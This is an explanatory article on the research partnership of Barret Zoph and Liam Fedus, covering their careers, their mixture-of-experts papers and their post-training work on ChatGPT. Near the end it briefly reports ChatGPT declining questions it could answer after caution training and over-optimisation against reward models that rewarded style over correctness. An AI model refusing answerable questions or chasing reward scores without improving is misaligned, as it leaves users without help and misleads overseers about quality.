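# The research partnership of Barret Zoph and Liam Fedus

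## Who are Barret Zoph and Liam Fedus, and what did they do together?

Barret Zoph and William (Liam) Fedus are machine-learning researchers who worked together at Google Brain, which was then Google's AI research group, and later at OpenAI. At Google they wrote papers on how to make language models much larger without a matching rise in the computation needed to run them. At OpenAI they worked on ChatGPT and, one after the other, led the team that turns raw models into usable assistants. Fedus has since co-founded Periodic Labs, which pairs AI with a physical laboratory. Zoph returned to Google in August 2026 after several moves.

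Their work concerns neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, researchers show it examples, measure its error and adjust every parameter to shrink the error, many thousands of times over. Large language models have billions of parameters. A dense model uses all of them to process every input, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times as much computation to run. The best-known papers by Zoph and Fedus are about mixture-of-experts models, which avoid this by using only a few parts of the network to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

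Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, which comes first and uses most of the computing, the model learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of it. The resulting model knows a lot but is awkward to use, and may answer a question with a list of further questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and people's judgments about which answers are better. Roughly speaking, the papers Zoph and Fedus led at Google are about designing and pre-training networks, and their jobs at OpenAI were about post-training.

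### Two routes to Google Brain

Zoph started in machine translation at the Information Sciences Institute in California. He then made his name with a 2016 paper, written with Quoc Le of Google, on neural architecture search. In this method, one network proposes a design for another, a computer trains the proposed network and measures its accuracy, and the first network receives that score as a reward. The proposals improve over many rounds, automating design work that people used to do by hand. On his personal web page, *Barret Zoph*, he calls this work an impetus for AutoML, Google's effort to automate machine learning. He and his colleagues later used similar searches for other parts of machine learning, including the optimizers that adjust a network's parameters and the distortions that researchers apply to training images.

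According to a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus studied physics at MIT and worked there on a dark-matter detector, where the task was to infer a particle's direction and energy from raw readings. He worked on a similar machine-learning problem as a graduate student in particle physics at UC San Diego, reconstructing particle tracks for CERN. He then tried to generate text with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train one network to make fakes and a second to spot them. GANs are already unstable, and text makes them more so, because words are discrete choices and the second network's corrections cannot flow back through them to the first.

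An email exchange with Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of GANs, helped draw Fedus to Google. He began there as an intern in 2016, using image networks to study dividing yeast cells. He later joined Google Brain and earned a doctorate at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. ML Anthology's *Goodfellow, Ian* page lists two 2018 papers that Fedus wrote as first author with Goodfellow, including *MaskGAN*, which generates text by filling in blanks.

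The two careers then run as follows:

- 2016: Fedus arrives at Google. Zoph, who spent six years at Google Brain, posts the architecture-search paper in November.
- 2022: both move to OpenAI.
- September 2024: Zoph, by then vice president of research for post-training, leaves OpenAI. He and Mira Murati, until then its chief technology officer, go on to co-found Thinking Machines Lab.
- October 2024: Fedus takes over post-training, by 机器之心's account.
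- March 2025: Fedus leaves OpenAI to start Periodic Labs.
- January 2026: Zoph returns to OpenAI with two Thinking Machines colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, noted that he would report to the head of applications and not to the head of research.
- June 2026: Zoph leaves OpenAI again, on the 19th according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026).
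- August 2026: Zoph announces a move to Google DeepMind, the product of a 2023 merger between Google Brain and DeepMind. He joins as vice president of research, as Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*.

Zoph and Thinking Machines give different accounts of his departure. According to The Independent, Murati told employees that there were issues with his performance and conduct. Zoph told The Wall Street Journal that the company fired him only after learning he was leaving, and never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* noted in August that neither he nor Google had said which team he would join or what he would be responsible for.

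### The joint papers

dblp's *Barret Zoph*, his entry in a public bibliography of computer science, has at least ten papers that name both men. They are very different kinds of paper, and the length of the author list is the quickest guide to which is which. Author order helps less. In Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting ResNets*, Zoph's name comes last of eight, yet the contribution statement at the back credits him and Irwan Bello with leading the research. Fedus, listed second, advised, and he and Zoph did most of the writing.

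| Paper | First posted | Authors | Places in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Switch Transformers* | January 2021 | 3 | Fedus 1st, Zoph 2nd |
| *Revisiting ResNets* | March 2021 | 8 | Fedus 2nd, Zoph last |
| *GLaM* | December 2021 | 27 | Zoph 11th, Fedus 12th |
| *ST-MoE* | February 2022 | 8 | Zoph 1st, Fedus last |
| *PaLM* | April 2022 | 67 | Fedus 37th, Zoph 42nd |
| *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | June 2022 | 16 | Zoph 5th, Fedus last |
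| *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* | September 2022 | 3 | Fedus 1st, Zoph last |
| *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* | October 2022 | 35 (journal version) | Zoph 4th, Fedus 6th |
| *Flan-MoE* | May 2023 | 20 | Zoph 8th, Fedus 9th |

The core of the partnership is three works on mixtures of experts: *Switch Transformers*, *ST-MoE* and the 2022 review. Noam Shazeer, also of Google, co-wrote the first two, and Jeff Dean, who long led Google's AI research, co-wrote the review. HumanX's speaker biography, *William (Liam) Fedus*, credits Fedus with leading *Switch Transformers*. On his own page, Zoph marks himself and Fedus as equal contributors to that paper, and himself, Bello and Fedus as equal contributors to *ST-MoE*. His page doesn't list Dean as an author of *ST-MoE*, but dblp does.

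It would be a mistake to credit *GLaM*, *PaLM* or GPT-4 to the pair. *GLaM* and *PaLM* were large Google language models built by dozens of people, and a name in the middle of such a long list shows that someone contributed, but not how much. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was also a company-wide document, and dblp has no entry for it under Zoph's name.

### Architecture or training?

Of the papers the two shaped closely, only *Revisiting ResNets* is about images rather than text. It also shows most clearly how they thought about evidence.

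By 2021, researchers had spent years publishing new architectures for image recognition. An architecture is the plan of a network's layers and connections. Accuracy kept rising on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. But researchers usually introduced a new architecture together with new training methods, and sometimes compared the combination with an older network trained using older methods. They often chose ResNet, a 2015 architecture with shortcuts that carry information past each group of layers. Bello and colleagues asked how much of the progress came from architecture, and how much from better training and from scaling, which is how a network is made bigger.

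They started with ResNet-200, a 200-layer network, and added modern methods one at a time. The score is the share of test photographs the network labels correctly on its first guess, averaged over two runs.

| Change, in order | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 passes through the training images | 79.0% |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Shrinks the training steps along a smooth curve | 79.3% |
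| Longer training | 350 passes instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Weight averaging | Averages the parameters over recent steps | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing | Discourages total certainty in any one label | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth | Skips random layers during training | 80.6% |
| RandAugment | Distorts the training images at random | 81.0% |
| Dropout | Blanks out random values near the output | 80.7% |
| Less weight decay | Eases a penalty on large parameters | 82.2% |
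| Squeeze-and-Excitation | Architecture: reweights the network's internal channels | 82.9% |
| ResNet-D | Architecture: rearranges how the network shrinks the image | 83.4% |

Training alone brought 3.2 of the 4.4 points, or about three quarters.

Two of the steps made things worse. Longer training hurt because the network began to overfit, or memorise its training images. It helps only when methods such as label smoothing and RandAugment are there to prevent this. Dropout hurt because weight decay already did a similar job, and the two together constrained the network too much. In a separate test on the smaller ResNet-50, reducing weight decay lowered accuracy by a full point when nothing else guarded against overfitting, but raised it by half a point when three other safeguards were in place. So the gain listed for each step depends partly on the order in which the steps were added. The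 three-quarters figure is also limited, because it compares training with two small architectural changes that others had used since 2018. The comparison with a really different architecture is stronger evidence for the larger claim.

First, though, they had to decide how to make a ResNet bigger. One can add layers (depth), add channels to each layer (width) or feed in larger images (resolution). Bello and colleagues trained networks across five widths, seven depths and five resolutions, each for the full 350 passes, and arrived at two rules:

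1. Where overfitting is a danger, as in long training on a limited set of images, add depth. Otherwise add width. With only 10 passes width won, with 100 the result was mixed, and with 350 depth won by a wide margin. Their guess at the reason is that width adds more parameters, and with them more room to memorise.
2. Raise image resolution slowly. The returns diminished beyond about 320 by 320 pixels, while the designers of the largest standard EfficientNet had gone to 600.

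Short experiments can give the wrong answer about the first rule. Anyone who had run only the 10-pass experiments would have concluded that width is best, which is wrong for the long runs that matter in practice.

EfficientNet, from 2019, was the leading family of networks, with few parameters and little arithmetic for its accuracy. The rescaled ResNets, which the team named ResNet-RS, reached similar accuracy while running 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips and 2.1 to 3.3 times faster on GPUs. For example, ResNet-RS-350 and EfficientNet-B6 both score 84.0%. The ResNet has 3.8 times the parameters and does 1.8 times the arithmetic, yet its training step takes 1.1 seconds, compared with 3.0 for EfficientNet, and needs less than half the memory. EfficientNet is slower because its operations do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, which leaves the chip waiting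 for data. The large images it uses make this worse.

The largest EfficientNet still scored higher than the largest ResNet-RS, at 84.7% against 84.4%, so the advantage of ResNet-RS was its speed at a given accuracy. That advantage held up with more data. With 130 million extra images labelled by another model, a ResNet-RS scored 86.2% against 86.1% for the matching EfficientNet and trained 4.7 times faster. The resolution rule also improved EfficientNet, but not enough to catch up with ResNet-RS.

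This is notable coming from Zoph, whose field was architecture search. The EfficientNet family grew out of that field. Its designers, who included Quoc Le, Zoph's co-author on the original search paper, found the smallest member by automated search and scaled it up to make the others. Now Zoph and his colleagues advised people to skip the search, pick a simple network that suits their chips, and use the resources saved to train it at several sizes. They argued that training and scaling can matter more than architecture. In his own one-line summary, Zoph went further and described progress in image classification as "primarily driven by improved training and scaling". The experiments support the milder claim better, because they compared one old design with one main rival, mostly on one dataset. The team noted that many of these training methods play no part in pre-training on hundreds of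 millions of images, and was unsure whether the scaling rules would carry over to tasks such as object detection. A follow-up that Zoph co-wrote later in 2021 found that a significant share of the gains in object detection also came from training and scaling.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had developed RandAugment with Zoph, was another of the eight authors. He and Zoph analysed the scaling experiments. Four years later, Cubuk and Fedus founded Periodic Labs.

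## How did their sparse language models work, and what did the experiments find?

The idea of dividing a network into experts goes back to the early 1990s. Its modern form comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), in which Noam Shazeer and colleagues built a layer of up to thousands of small networks and ran only a few of them on each input. Zoph and Fedus worked with Shazeer first to simplify that layer and then to make it reliable.

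### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A Transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the feed-forward layers with a set of experts, which all have the same shape but different parameters. When a token (by now a list of numbers) reaches such a layer, four things happen:

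1. A small learned layer, the router, computes one score for each expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With n experts and scores x₁ to xₙ, the probability for expert i is exp(xᵢ) ÷ (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).
3. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its probability and adds up the results.

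Step 4 lets the router learn. The router either picks an expert or doesn't, so training can't adjust the choice directly, but it can raise or lower the probability that scales the expert's output.

Shazeer's 2017 team conjectured that each token had to be sent to at least two experts, reasoning that the router could learn only by comparing experts on the same token. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer sent each token to just one expert and found that the router still learned. Using one expert instead of two reduces routing computation, halves the number of tokens each expert needs room for, and reduces communication between chips.

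### Capacity and balance

The experts sit on different chips, and Google's TPUs need to know the size of every batch in advance. So each expert has a fixed number of places:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, an even split would give each expert 128 tokens, and the factor raises that to 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, the layer drops 40 of them. A dropped token skips the expert and passes to the next layer through a shortcut called a residual connection. In the Switch experiments, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens. With a larger factor, the layer drops fewer tokens but wastes more memory and computation on empty places. Even at 1.25, at least 256 of the 1,280 places in this example stay empty.

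Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few favourites, and the remaining experts barely train. Fedus and his co-authors therefore added a penalty to the error that training tries to shrink:

balancing loss = α × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here f is the share of tokens that an expert receives and P is the average probability the router gives it. With 8 experts in perfect balance, every f and P is 1/8 and the loss equals α. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 8α. Training can't directly adjust f, which is calculated from token counts, but it can adjust P, so it lowers the probabilities of the busiest experts. The team set α to 0.01 after trying powers of ten from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

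In a test with 128 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, the single-expert Switch model reached a set level of quality in 65.0 hours, compared with 80.7 for the two-expert version. With a capacity factor of 2.0, the two-expert version was faster, at 68.7 hours compared with 72.8. Switch's advantage depended on a low capacity factor, which the largest models have to use anyway because memory is scarce.

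### Faster than which model?

In *Switch Transformers*, a model with 64 experts matched the quality of T5-Base, a dense Google model with 223 million parameters, in one-seventh of the training time. Accounts of the paper that say "seven times faster" are referring to this comparison. Both models did the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the Switch model used about 3.8 billion parameters, 17 times as many as T5-Base.

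Fedus and colleagues also compared their sparse models with bigger dense models, which a team with more resources could train instead. The Switch model reached the same quality as T5-Large 2.5 times faster, even though T5-Large does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Their biggest model was 4 times faster than T5-XXL, the largest T5 model. In a multilingual test, the sparse model beat its dense counterpart in all 101 languages, and in 91% of them it needed no more than a quarter of the training steps.

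These are gains in pre-training, and the extra parameters still take up memory. The team tried distillation, which trains a small dense model to imitate a large sparse one. The small model had a twentieth of the parameters but kept only about 30% of the quality gain. Adding experts also brought diminishing returns, though models with as few as two experts still improved on dense ones.

### The 1.6-trillion-parameter model

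The last column of the table shows how well each of the two largest Switch models predicts text. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per sparse layer | Operations per sequence | Score after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | none | 6.3 trillion | −1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 64 | 6.3 trillion | −1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 2,048 | 0.89 trillion | −1.043 |

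Switch-C, the most famous of their sparse models, does only a seventh as much computation as T5-XXL. In *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) say it uses as much computation as a dense model with 2 billion parameters. Switch-XXL has a quarter as many parameters as Switch-C but predicts text better.

When the paper came out, AI Business' *Google Brain unveils trillion-parameter AI language model, the largest yet* (2021) put Switch-C at nine times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, but warned that their architectures were too different for a proper comparison. That warning is important because GPT-3 is a dense model with 175 billion parameters, which makes it almost 90 times as large as Switch-C when measured by computation.

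Before Switch, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) had trained a translation model with a trillion parameters for *GShard*, but they ran into numerical instability and left its results out of the paper. Shazeer was an author of both papers, so the Switch team would have known this. HumanX's claim that Fedus led "the first trillion-parameter neural networks" is therefore too broad. Zoph claims only the first trillion-parameter *language model*, and *Trillions of Parameters*, a DeepLearning.AI article, calls Switch the first published work to exceed a trillion. Both narrower claims are defensible.

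### Making training stable

Switch left two problems unsolved. Training could become unstable, with the model's error jumping, and the largest models did worse than expected when fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task).

The Switch team had reduced the instability by starting from smaller parameters and by running the router, but not the rest of the model, in 32-bit numbers. This was enough for Switch-C but not for Switch-XXL, which does far more arithmetic per token. In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and colleagues traced much of the instability to rounding. Computers store large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and softmax magnifies small differences between scores. Suppose ten experts score 128 and one scores 128.5. The common 16-bit format rounds 128.5 to 128, and the leading expert's probability falls from 14.2% to 9.1%. The same thing happens with 32-bit numbers at higher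 scores.

Their remedy, the router z-loss, is a second penalty that keeps the scores small:

router z-loss = (1/B) × Σ [log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))]²

The sum runs over the B tokens in the batch. When one score is large, the logarithm is close to that score, so the penalty grows roughly with the score's square. The team multiplied the penalty by 0.001 before adding it to the total. Capping the scores wouldn't work as well, because the cap comes after the rounding and is itself a crude kind of rounding.

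To test this, they needed a model large enough to become unstable but small enough to train repeatedly. They chose a 32-expert model that became unstable in about a third of runs, and trained it on multilingual text, which makes instability worse.

| Change | Stable runs | Score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | −1.755 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | −1.741 |
| Random noise in the router's input | 3 of 3 | −1.777 |
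| Dropout | 3 of 3 | −1.822 |
| Simpler feed-forward layers | 3 of 3 | −1.849 |
| No learned scaling in normalisation | 3 of 3 | −2.020 |
| Tight limit on each training update | 3 of 3 | −4.206 |

Training was stable in all three runs with every remedy, but only the z-loss did not reduce the model's quality. Three runs are weak evidence of stability, since a model that fails a third of the time would still get through three in a row about 30% of the time. The team's later work is more convincing evidence, because they trained a model with over three times Switch-XXL's computation and credit the z-loss with making that possible.

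### Why fine-tuning disappointed

Switch-XXL predicted text better than T5-XXL but scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with 87.5 against 89.3. It had trained on only about half as much text at that point. On trivia questions it scored higher, with 47.5 against 42.9. The extra parameters therefore seemed to help with stored knowledge more than with reasoning.

Zoph and colleagues suspected overfitting, so they compared a sparse and a dense model on two SuperGLUE tasks of very different sizes. The sparse model learned its training examples faster on both. It also did better on unseen examples in the task with 138,000 training examples, but worse in the task with 250. In a broader comparison, the sparse model likewise beat its dense counterpart on almost every task and lost only on the two smallest.

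In fine-tuning, sparse models did best with small batches and high learning rates, and dense models with nearly the opposite settings. A sparse model fine-tuned with settings borrowed from a dense one could lose the whole benefit of its pre-training. Updating only the experts, which held about 80% of the parameters, hurt performance badly, while updating only the other parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. Dropping tokens mattered surprisingly little. A model that dropped 10.6% of them scored 86.5 on SuperGLUE, and one that dropped 0.3% scored 86.7.

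They also revised the earlier advice to send each token to only one expert. At eight times the training scale of the Switch experiments, two experts per token did slightly better than one. The gain was about a twentieth of what they got from tripling the size of a dense model, and the slowdown was negligible.

The final model, ST-MoE-32B, has 269 billion parameters, 64 large experts per sparse layer and about the computation of a 32-billion-parameter dense model. That is roughly a sixth of Switch-C's parameters and 23 times its arithmetic. Its fine-tuned results were the best yet on many tests:

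| Test | Previous best | ST-MoE-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| XSum (summarising news) | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| WebQuestions, without reference material | 42.8 | 47.4 |

The model fell short on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with an exact-match score of 90.8 against T5-XXL's 91.3. On TriviaQA it scored 62.3, well below GLaM's 74.8. GLaM, an earlier sparse model from Google, used only a single example and no fine-tuning. Still, the results supported the paper's main point, which its conclusion describes as tempering "the over-exuberance for scale" of *Switch Transformers*, the team's own paper from a year earlier.

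### What do the experts specialise in?

When Zoph and his co-authors traced which tokens went to which experts, they found that the experts' specialities were much shallower than subjects like law or chemistry. Some experts mostly received punctuation, and others verbs, proper names, numbers, articles and conjunctions, or words for colour and position. In every sparse layer, at least one expert specialised in the markers that stand for blanks in the training text.

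All of this specialization was in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input. In the decoder, which writes the output, the routing of those markers was almost uniform. The multilingual model didn't divide its experts by language either, and the English "for" and the French "pour" could go to the same expert. The team attributed this to the balancing loss, which works on small groups of text, usually two to four sequences. If a group is all in French, the loss pushes every expert to take some French.

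They picked out the clear examples, while many others showed no visible pattern. They were also puzzled that models with fixed or random routing performed about as well, even though those models learn no specialisation of this kind.

### When is a sparse model the better choice?

In their review with Jeff Dean, Fedus and Zoph concluded that sparse models are the better choice when computation is the limit and there are many machines to hold the parameters, as in large training runs or busy services. When memory is the limit, they favored dense models, because a sparse model always performs worse than a dense one with the same number of parameters. The three also found that sparse models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right, and that they matched the calibration of dense models that used ten times the computation.

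Their review left open whether sparsity still helps in very large models. Aidan Clark and colleagues had found that its advantage shrinks as models grow, and would disappear in models using about as much computation as a 900-billion-parameter dense model. But Clark's team had trained every model on just 130 billion tokens, so the review suggested repeating the analysis with more. It also left open why sparse models handle unfamiliar kinds of text less well, and whether a few large experts are better than many small ones.

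### What survives in current models

Many of the models whose parameters anyone can download are now sparse. One example is Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts from Arcee, the American lab that the U.S. Department of Energy chose as its first partner for open scientific models. The details have changed a good deal, but the basic scheme, in which the router picks experts for each token, has lasted. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls it the dominant setting in the field.

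Sparse models have shifted from sending each token to one expert to sending it to several. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model that sends each token to 8 small experts, plus shared experts that process every token. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) describes many small experts with a shared core as the recent pattern. On the review's question about expert size, practice has moved from the few large experts of ST-MoE towards many small ones.

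DeepSeek-V3 eliminates token dropping in both training and inference because the load across its experts stays even enough that no tokens need to be dropped.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still calls the balancing loss a standard remedy, but its drawbacks are now clearer. An even load suits the hardware, but the model may need an uneven one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that too strong a loss directly interferes with the model's learning to predict text. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) describes a mechanism in which the loss makes every token adjust the router's parameters for every expert, including experts that never processed it. In the paper's experiments, this left the parameters for different experts nearly three times more alike than a newer method did.

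DeepSeek-V3 uses that newer method. It adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, and after every training step lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not the weight of their outputs, so it doesn't conflict with the main training goal. DeepSeek also kept a very weak version of the balancing loss, with essentially the Switch formula, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps both. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out a deeper problem with both methods, which respond to how busy the experts are but don't measure whether a different expert would have predicted a given token better.

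In ST-MoE, Zoph and his co-authors tried balancing the load across the whole batch instead of within small groups, and usually got worse models. But more recent work cited in *Expert Threshold Routing* finds that balancing across all devices makes training steadier and the experts more specialised.

**The router z-loss** does not appear in the description of DeepSeek-V3's architecture, possibly because DeepSeek-V3 scores each expert separately, without the softmax across all experts where rounding caused problems. Other model families may still use it.

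DeepSeek-V4 uses fixed routing in its first few mixture-of-experts layers. A preset formula chooses the experts for each token based on the token's number in the vocabulary, so the choice is not learned.

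## What did they do on ChatGPT, and what have they said about its limits and risks?

OpenAI's GPT-4 credits list Zoph and Fedus under reinforcement learning, alignment and evaluation. Neither is listed under architecture in the pre-training credits, though they had worked on that subject at Google.

### Who did what

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it thanked more than 80 people at the end of its blog post. It listed John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, first and Zoph second, followed by ten people, including Fedus, in alphabetical order by first name. This order suggests that Schulman and Zoph led the work, though OpenAI didn't give anyone's role. Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, says Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT.

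It was more specific about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has 23 core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment, among them:

- Schulman, overall lead
- Zoph, overall training lead
- Fedus, data flywheel lead (a data flywheel is a cycle in which people's use of a product generates data that improves it)
- Shengjia Zhao, reward model lead
- Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, alignment co-leads
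- Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang, co-leads for refusals and model safety

Zoph and Fedus both worked on the datasets, the main training runs and the evaluations of ChatGPT. Zoph is also credited for model safety and refusals, and Fedus for the system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that takes images, lists both men in the same group, for deployment, alignment and post-training research. Their jobs had diverged by the time of o1, the 2024 model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI named Fedus as one of seven leaders of the reasoning research and listed Zoph under executive leadership, for "organization". dblp also lists Zoph among the many authors of the system cards for o1 and GPT-4o.

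Zoph wrote in his departure note, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* printed in full, that he "helped build the post-training team from scratch with John Schulman and others". Schulman co-led that team until he left for Anthropic in August 2024, NBC DFW reported. *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* (McKay, 2024) reports that Fedus took over after Zoph left. When Zoph returned to OpenAI in 2026, he ran enterprise sales, according to *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026), so that stint doesn't add to his post-training record.

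Journalists often call Fedus a co-creator of ChatGPT. That's fair, as long as it leaves room for at least eleven others.

### How OpenAI settled on a chatbot

In an October 2026 podcast summarised by 机器之心, Fedus said that on his first day at OpenAI, co-founder Greg Brockman showed the new recruits GPT-4, which had just finished training. Fedus thought it was about a year and a half ahead of anything he had seen. But it still made things up and failed at maths, and nobody knew how to turn it into something valuable.

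With the planned release of GPT-4 about six months away, the team considered a writing assistant, a coding assistant and a meeting assistant that would take notes and send out to-do lists. Some people were especially keen on the meeting assistant. Schulman settled the question by insisting that the product stay general, which meant a chatbot.

In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), Fedus and his colleagues tell much the same story and describe a second argument about timing. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher on the team, said Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, with the support of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

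Forbes gave a different account in February 2023, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Forbes reported that Altman and others shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on specialised tools, then revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Both accounts could be true if Schulman won the argument for a chatbot more than once. In both, the narrower products were serious rivals to the chatbot.

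In early tests, the team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth used it every day. At the time, he took the indifference of the rest as a bad sign. In 2026 he put more weight on the few who loved it and complained after every update that they preferred the previous model.

Developers had been able to use a version of the GPT-3.5 series model behind ChatGPT for months before it launched. Fedus thinks the important change was from completing text to holding a conversation. To get a poem in a certain style from the older interface, a user might have to write an introduction to a newly discovered poem by a famous author and let the model continue, while a ChatGPT user could just ask. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), he said the team hadn't wanted to oversell the model as a fundamental advance, because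 its training was so similar to that of an earlier model, InstructGPT. But the added conversational data turned out to make a big difference. Most employees guessed in an internal poll that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it passed a million within five days.

### Learning from preferences

The method behind both models was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus called the first version of ChatGPT "a very standard RLHF pipeline". It had three steps:

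1. **Supervised examples.** Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. The pre-trained model learned to imitate the assistant's side.
2. **A reward model.** The trainers ranked several alternative answers to the same message. A second network learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI did this with Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that Schulman had developed with colleagues in 2017 and that limits how far each update can change the model.

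OpenAI went through the process several times.

The second step relies on a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

loss = −ln(probability the formula gives to the answer people chose)

If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the formula uses the difference of 0.8 to give A a 69% chance of being the preferred answer. The loss is 0.37 if the trainer chose A and 1.17 if the trainer chose B. In the second case, training makes a larger correction, lowering A's score and raising B's. A ranking of four answers contains six such pairs.

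The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability as any other pair 0.8 apart. A higher score means that people would probably choose that answer over one with a lower score, not that the answer is good in any absolute sense. The formula also doesn't account for whether either answer is true.

### Style without correctness

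Fedus's main criticism of the early reward models, made in 2026, is that they captured style, intent and form but were insensitive to whether the maths, code or facts were right. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up what the reward function encoded as "be a friendly assistant".

Suppose a trainer compares two answers to 17 × 24. One shows neat steps but arrives at 418, and the other gives only the correct answer, 408. A trainer in a hurry may choose the first, and that choice trains the reward model to score neat steps highly.

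Others at OpenAI had noticed the problem before Fedus. In its launch post, the company warned that ChatGPT could write plausible but incorrect answers. It said one reason was that in reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Supervised examples were also flawed, because the trainer who writes an ideal answer may know things the model doesn't. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers and partly on over-optimisation, in which a model's reward score keeps rising after its answers stop improving.

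Still, Fedus's claim is a little too strong if it means preference training does nothing for accuracy. In the same launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful outputs from earlier models. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that post-training had improved GPT-4's factuality, as quoted in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). People notice some mistakes when they compare answers, and a reward model can learn from that, but mistakes they can't see or don't have time to check remain a problem.

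Fedus favours verifiable rewards for tasks whose answers can be checked. His example is the question "What is 2 plus 2?", where a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. Because the check is reliable, researchers can train against it much harder than they could against a reward model. He credits the success of coding agents to verifiable rewards and extra computation while answering, which lets a model try something, see it fail and adjust. He used to test new models on his own quantum mechanics question. They all answered it badly until reasoning models arrived, and he was struck that these could correct themselves.

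Post-training has since added verifiable rewards but still uses preference training. In November 2026, Lambert, a post-training researcher, listed supervised examples, human feedback and verifiable rewards as the field's three methods. In Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, Josh McGrath of OpenAI said that the optimisation methods for human feedback and verifiable rewards belong to the same mathematical family and differ in their data.

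Many of the things people want from an assistant can't be checked against a correct answer. Fedus faced this problem when his team brought reasoning models into ChatGPT, which is among the work he is proudest of. A model that thinks for three minutes before replying to "How are you?" is a bad product, even if its reply is perfect, and planning an essay requires a different kind of reasoning from solving an equation. He also thinks ChatGPT could succeed with its early reward models because it only had to be useful enough, not right about everything. He believes the underlying model mattered too, and doubts that the same training would have worked on GPT-3.

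### User feedback and early release

Fedus's other favourite achievement is the data flywheel, the part of GPT-4 he led. He says his team found predictable scaling laws for improving models with user feedback, so they could forecast the gain as the feedback grew. 机器之心's summary has no figures for this.

It fits with his support for what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems early and often. He argues that this gives the public time to adapt to what is coming and lets developers find out where their systems fail. OpenAI gave a similar reason in the launch post, where it asked users to report harmful answers, including kinds of problems it didn't yet know about.

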